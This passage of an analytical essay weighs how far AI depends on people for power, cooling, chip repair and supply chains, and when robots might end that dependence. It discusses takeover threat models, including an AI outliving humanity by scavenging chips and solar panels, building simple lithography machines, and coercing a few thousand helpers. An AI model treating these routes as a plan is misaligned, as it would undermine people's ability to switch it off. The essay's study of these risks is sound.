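| Source of caution | Plant cools the agent's only computer | Agent has a tested replacement | Plant cools a hospital |
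|---|---|---|---|
| General habit of caution | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Concern for people | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Reasoning about its own dependence | 80% | 20% | 20% |

A real model would probably show a mixture. The difference between the first two versions would measure how much of its caution came from needing the plant. Researchers could repeat the experiment with weaker and stronger models from the same family, giving some the risk-averse character, some the mineral keeper's, and some neither. If Neyer's prediction is right, the difference should grow with capability even in models that nobody had trained to be cautious. Researchers could also count how often each agent read the maintenance records before touching the plant, which would show whether it looked for dependencies nobody had pointed out.

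One weakness of such an experiment is that models have read many stories about machines that protect their power supply, and might imitate them. An unfamiliar dependency, such as a harmless-looking file that the agent's computer needs in order to restart, would make imitation less likely. A model might also recognise the simulation as a test, so researchers would have to check its internal activity for signs of this.

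Testing how a model behaves when the stakes are very large is harder. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral about $10 and cautious about $10 million, so its behaviour at one scale did not predict its behaviour at another. Researchers could raise the stakes inside the simulation and see whether the pattern held, but they could not offer the model a believable chance to take control of the world.

For people, the version with the replacement matters most, because an AI may one day have replacements for them too.

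## What present AI depends on, and how long it will need people

No present AI has a tested replacement for the people who keep it running. A leading model is a very large set of numbers that does nothing until chips load it and carry out the calculations. The chips need power, cooling, and staff to restart machines that hang and replace parts that fail.

### Power, cooling and repairs

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, thinks electricity will limit AI before chips do. Fortune (2025) reports his estimate that AI in the United States will need another 92 gigawatts, nearly ninety times what the New Carlisle site could supply to its computing hardware. Data centres have batteries and diesel generators for emergencies, but the fuel on site usually lasts a few days at most.

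Some of an AI's needs are far more urgent than others. The table uses the planned lifetimes that *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) gives for Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer.

| What the AI needs | If nobody supplies or maintains it | Planned life of the equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Chips stop once batteries and fuel run out | 25 years |
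| Cooling | Chips soon slow down or shut off | 20 years |
| Chips | Capacity shrinks as chips fail | 10 years, the first 6 in heavy use |
| Data storage | Drives fail one by one | 9 years |

Chips also need attention long before they wear out. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 855 days of records from a University of Illinois cluster with 1,168 GPUs. Each server was available 99.5% of the time on average, or down for about seven minutes a day. Eight outages affected the whole system. Their causes included network faults, file storage problems and a tornado that disrupted the power supply, but no broken GPUs.

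Many of the faults left a GPU stuck but undamaged until staff reset it. One memory fault repeated for 17 days because nobody was monitoring it closely enough. The most vulnerable component was a helper processor that Nvidia had added to make its GPUs faster. When it failed, staff usually had to restart the whole server. Servers averaged 82 days between these failures. If the failures occurred at random, half of the servers would have one within about eight weeks. An unattended data centre could therefore lose much of its capacity within months, even with nearly all of its chips undamaged.

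An AI that controlled the servers could send many of the restart commands itself. Other faults, such as a loose GPU, would need a person or robot to fix them. The cluster had 2,136 failures of the helper processor but only 31 cases in which a server lost contact with a GPU, a fault commonly caused by a loose connection. So the AI could probably handle most of these faults without physical help.

### How long the chips last

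AI Impacts gives GPUs a life of five to seven years, and Heninger relies partly on this figure when he argues that an AI that killed everyone would doom itself. SpaceDaily reports that critics of AI companies' accounting expect chips to last only two or three years, while Nvidia defends four to six. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traced one popular claim, "three years at most", to a social media post that quoted an unnamed Google engineer, whom a research firm had probably paid for an interview.

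Another common figure, repeated in *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025), is that about 9% of GPUs fail each year. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) traces the figure to Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs. Faulty GPUs and their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days, or about nine interruptions a year for every 100 GPUs. An interruption does not necessarily mean the GPU has failed permanently, since most memory errors need only a restart and a switch to spare memory.

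Counts of replaced chips are much lower. Zeoli reports that staff at the Illinois cluster replaced six of 1,056 GPUs, or 0.36% a year for Nvidia's A100 and 0.82% for its successor, the H100. The H100 rate is very uncertain because it comes from only two replacements in five months. The table shows what each rate would mean if it stayed constant.

| Chips that fail each year | Still working after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
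|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36% | 98% | 96% | 93% |
| 0.82% | 96% | 92% | 85% |
| 9% | 62% | 39% | 15% |

Failure rates probably rise as chips age. Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, provides one of the best long records of chip failure. According to Goedecke, more than 95% of the GPUs in its best-cooled cages survived three years. After six years, survival in those cages ranged from over 90% in the lowest positions to over 60% in the highest. Min, Wang and Chen (2026) also note in *SSH-Net* that a GPU's position in its cabinet can affect how soon it fails. An AI could therefore run its chips cooler to make them last longer.

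Companies often retire chips that still work. Google Cloud withdrew one GPU model nine years after its launch and Microsoft withdrew another after eight, and Zeoli says neither had stopped working. A newer chip may do five times the work for twice the electricity, so a company short of power has good reason to switch. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* adds that a working chip is worth almost nothing once its electricity and cooling cost more than its output sells for. People were still arguing over how to account for this in late November 2026, when Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, warned that old chips that still work do not prove the investment pays off.

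Heninger's figure is therefore about right for how long operators keep a GPU at its hardest work, but probably too short for how long the chip could run. An AI that had lost its suppliers would not retire chips to save money. It would have years to find replacements for worn chips, but might have only days if its power supply were failing.

### Who makes the chips

The supply of new chips depends on very few companies. Epoch AI estimates that total computing capacity from AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold each year since 2022. Nvidia's designs provide over 60% of that capacity, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. These designers rely on TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Cotra calls TSMC the bottleneck, because demand from AI companies is already straining its capacity. TSMC relies on the Dutch company ASML, the only seller of the most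 advanced lithography machines, which use ultraviolet light to print circuits on silicon.

At that rate of growth, about 70% of all AI computing capacity is less than a year old. If chip production stopped tomorrow, AI's growth would stop almost at once, but the existing AIs would have hardware for years.

An AI without people would eventually have to do all this work itself. Cotra describes robots that mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and put up the buildings and power stations the chips need. They would also have to find new materials when old sources ran out, and protect the system from solar storms and from pollution caused by their own industry.

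### Interruptions in 2025 and 2026

Recent interruptions have come from several parts of this system. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's automatic software for managing internet addresses disrupted its cloud services in Virginia, and with them many websites and apps around the world. The software had left an address record empty and could not repair it, so engineers had to correct it by hand. On 18 November, a configuration file at the internet company Cloudflare grew too large for the program that read it, which made ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many users, although the models had not failed. Each company fixed the fault within a day.

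Physical damage can last longer. In September 2025, a battery caught fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, while workers were moving the centre's backup batteries. Like the metal plates at the Fermi 1 reactor, the batteries were there to make the system safer. The fire shut down 647 government systems and destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files that were not backed up elsewhere.

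Governments can also cut off supplies deliberately. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In April 2025 it extended the restrictions to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers, and in July it said it would allow sales again. The founder of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, said in 2024 that its problem was the chip ban, not money. Even so, in January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones, partly because its engineers had found ways to train models with less computing power. Their skill made the company less vulnerable to the restrictions, but it still needed chips.

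Anthropic, an American company, disabled its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after a US export control order on 12 June 2026 (*US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, The Express Tribune, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing national security concerns (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026), and the models returned the next day.

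The order applied to Anthropic's most capable models, so greater capability seems to have exposed them to a hazard that weaker models did not face. The order did not result from a fault in any chip or power line, so in the decision models this hazard would raise *p*, the chance that people switch an AI off, and leave *q*, its chance of breaking down without them, unchanged. The order lasted 18 days and shows that people could still turn off two of the world's leading models at short notice, but a single case is not enough to show how often this will happen.

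### When AI could manage alone

Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when self-sufficient AI will arrive. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Lee puts the chance of it arriving within twenty years at under 10%, gives a median of fifty years, and thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance that it never arrives.

Lee gives an early arrival very little chance. If the chance were the same every year, a median of fifty years would imply a 24% chance within twenty years. Lee's lower figure makes sense because he expects two steps in sequence. Engineers would first have to build a robot as capable as a human body, and factories would then need another 10 to 20 years to turn the prototype into hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable machines.

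Cotra and Lee disagree first about what limits robots. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but these are not yet very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is the software that controls them, and expects it to improve as AI does. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, while it is easier to make a robot dance than to make it pick something up without crushing it. He accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most jobs if people redesigned other machines for them, perhaps with bigger knobs.

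AI's recent success in mathematics supports Cotra's expectation of better software, but it isn't evidence about motors or skin. Lee also worries about durability. A human body can work for decades with food and rest, and a cut finger heals. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week would be useless in most jobs, however clever its software.

Lee bases this partly on Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches on university campuses. The robots worked well when he visited in about 2020, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. Six years later the company was much bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere. He suspects that repairs, human helpers and thin profits slowed it down. Self-driving cars also took many years to go from handling 99% of situations to handling nearly all of them.

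Even with a good design, robots would take time to build. The table assumes that factories make 10,000 adequate robots in the first year and raise production at a steady rate.

| Yearly growth in production | Years to build 10 million robots | Years to build 100 million | Years to build a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 21 | 27 |
| Doubling | 10 | 13 | 17 |
| Tripling | 7 | 9 | 11 |

On these figures, Cotra's ten-year timeline is possible if production at least doubles every year and ten million robots are enough. But the first robots would already have to be good enough, and today's probably are not. How long the robots last matters most once growth slows. A hundred million robots that each lasted two years would need fifty million replacements a year, which robots would also have to make.

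### What the engineers know

Lee also asks what would happen if everybody in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of what the workers know is unwritten, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

Cotra suggests two ways AIs could acquire this knowledge. Companies, which would profit from producing more chips, could train AIs on it while the workers were still there. Or AIs could come to learn quickly enough to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error. The first is more convincing because the AI could learn from people who already know what works. The AI would also have a reason to keep those people employed until it had finished learning from them.

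Lee doubts that automation would make a chip factory much more profitable, because machines already do most of the routine work and he expects the remaining workers to mainly handle repairs and unusual problems. Their interviewer, Clara Collier, pointed out that American attempts to expand chip-making suffer from a shortage of trained workers, which would give companies a strong motive to automate. She also asked who would bother to automate the thousands of less profitable suppliers. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over many different jobs at about the same time, as language models did with writing, coding and conversation.

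Nobody has published the evidence that would settle much of this. Cotra wants someone to map which steps at TSMC and in power generation humans still do, and she would take any fall in their number as a sign that her forecast was on track. Lee would pay more attention to the number, cost and durability of humanoid robots, because he expects specialised machines to do 95% to 99% of a job and leave the rest to a person. If specialised machines took over more steps, Cotra would therefore see support for her forecast, but Lee would be much less persuaded.

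### How many people an AI would need

The last few per cent of the work could still require many people. Suppose the supply chain has 100,000 mines, factories, power stations and other sites, and robots do almost all the work. If each site needs one person on call at all times, and five people share the shifts, the AI still needs 500,000 people. Better robots at the same sites would not reduce that number until some sites could run without anyone on call.

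Cotra suggests a milestone short of full self-sufficiency, in which about a thousand unskilled people wearing head cameras and earpieces follow an AI's instructions while millions of robots do the rest of the work. Lee thinks such a society would need tens of millions of people, but that it could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything. He hopes people would refuse to live that way.

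The number of people an AI needs matters because, as Cotra points out, it could take control while it still needed them. If it needed only a few thousand, it might find enough volunteers or force enough people to help. An AI that needed tens of millions would have to control or persuade the population of a large country.

Planned Obsolescence divides the transition into three thresholds. An industry reaches adequacy when machines can produce something without people, however slowly. At parity, removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the people would. At supremacy, people only get in the way, as they now do in chess. Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later, and supremacy perhaps a year after that. The resulting AIs would learn physical skills from much less data, and chip and power production would follow as factories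 built enough robots.

If she is right about the order, AIs will for a time be able to do AI research without people but still need them for nearly everything physical. An AI in that position would understand its dependence better than present models understand theirs, and would have strong reasons to end it.

The microscopic self-copying machines that Yudkowsky describes might avoid most of this. Cotra can imagine a superintelligence directing laboratory work to develop something similar, perhaps partly biological. Lee accepts that a clever enough AI would probably find some such technology, but thinks developing it could take decades. He compares this to flight, where people build aircraft that outperform birds in some ways, but nobody can build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch.

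### Starting again from scrap

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* considers chip factories the main obstacle to an AI doing without people. But an AI might not have to rebuild today's chip industry. In one scenario, every human suddenly dies, leaving one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on one chip and has a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from houses and data centres, and each set runs another copy of the AI. They also build more robots from scrap.

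Supporters of this argument note that solar panels can last 30 years and that the AI would look after its chips very carefully. Student-built robots that cost about $20,000 and have no fingers can already vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal. The AI would have decades to learn to make chips.

An AI could also choose a simpler way to make chips. Today's chip industry aims for low cost, and ASML's machines are extremely complicated because they have to print circuits quickly. Electron-beam lithography draws the circuit with a narrow beam of electrons. It is much slower, but the machines are easier to build and can draw finer detail. Suppose a machine takes ten days to draw one layer of a wafer, and each wafer needs 60 layers. A million machines would still finish about 1,700 wafers a day. People would never pay for that many machines at that speed, but an AI with no competitors might build them.

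This would simplify only one part of chip-making. The AI would still need very pure silicon, chemicals, vacuum pumps, and equipment to deposit and etch each layer. A million simple machines also have many parts that can break.

A critic objected that without people, power stations would fail within weeks or months and the grid probably within days, so the AI would lose its electricity long before it could make anything. The reply was that the AI's solar panel would not depend on the grid. Many home solar systems switch off when the grid fails, but a good electrical engineer could rewire one with car batteries and ordinary parts. The critic then accepted that such an AI could rebuild a supply chain "painfully and slowly". The critic had earlier suggested that recovery without modern industry might take 300 to 3,000 years.

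The scenario also requires a very efficient AI. An H100 can draw 700 watts, while a 400-watt solar panel might average only 70 watts over day and night. Each chip would need about ten panels and batteries, and today's leading models need several chips. If Anyone Builds It's *But won’t we run out of data* points out that a human runs on about 100 watts, so intelligence does not inherently need so much power. It adds that leading AI hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year. At that rate, the same calculation would need a tenth of the power after seven years, so an AI that waited would have better chips to scavenge.

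An AI might also run on many scattered chips working together. Fortune (2025) describes networks of unused chips in homes, offices and universities, which can be slower than a data centre but more resilient when some machines fail. However, the AI would also have to keep the internet connections between them running.

The records from Titan and Illinois suggest that well-kept chips can last for years, so whether scavenged machines would decay too soon depends mostly on whether the robots can replace themselves before they wear out. Suppose a robot can spend half its time building others, and each new robot takes 30 days of work. A robot that lasts 100 days builds 1.7 replacements on average, so the number of robots grows. One that lasts 50 days builds only 0.8, so the number shrinks until none are left. Spare parts would become harder to find as the nearest scrap ran out, so the AI would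 eventually have to make its own.

The scenario weakens Heninger's claim that killing everyone would be suicide for an AI, because a small, efficient AI with a few good robots might survive. But, as he argues, the AI could not be sure it would survive without testing this. If it ran on thousands of chips in a single data centre, as leading models do now, it would first have to move to equipment that worked without the grid.

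### When people cannot do without AI

People are also coming to depend on AI. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, its customers could turn to other models or do the work themselves. Switching off an AI that ran hospitals, payments and the power grid would be much harder, especially if the staff who once did that work had left or forgotten how to do it.

Suppose people suspect that an AI will cause a disaster with harm of 100 units, and that switching it off for good would prevent this but lose them *L* units. If they care only about the average result, they should switch it off when

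chance of disaster × 100 > *L*

When *L* is 1, a 1% chance of disaster is enough to justify shutdown. If people come to rely on the AI so heavily that *L* is 30, they should keep it running until the chance passes 30%. They might then be right to accept a risk they would never have agreed to at the start.

Such reliance makes the AI safer from people but does not make them safer from it. The dependence may also become one-sided, since better robots could reduce the AI's need for people, who need it more with each job they hand over. Planned Obsolescence predicts that once people have become useless in AI production, every country will rely entirely on an automated military, and AIs could easily take over if they wanted to.

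Handing work to AI need not lead to this. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation permanently disempowers people only if they lose any realistic way to take back control. People could keep the right to make decisions, other systems that could replace the AI, and institutions able to change the arrangement. For example, a hospital might practise running without AI for one day a month. Such drills would take time and money, so a hospital that skipped them would look more efficient, but it would be less prepared if it had to switch the AI off.
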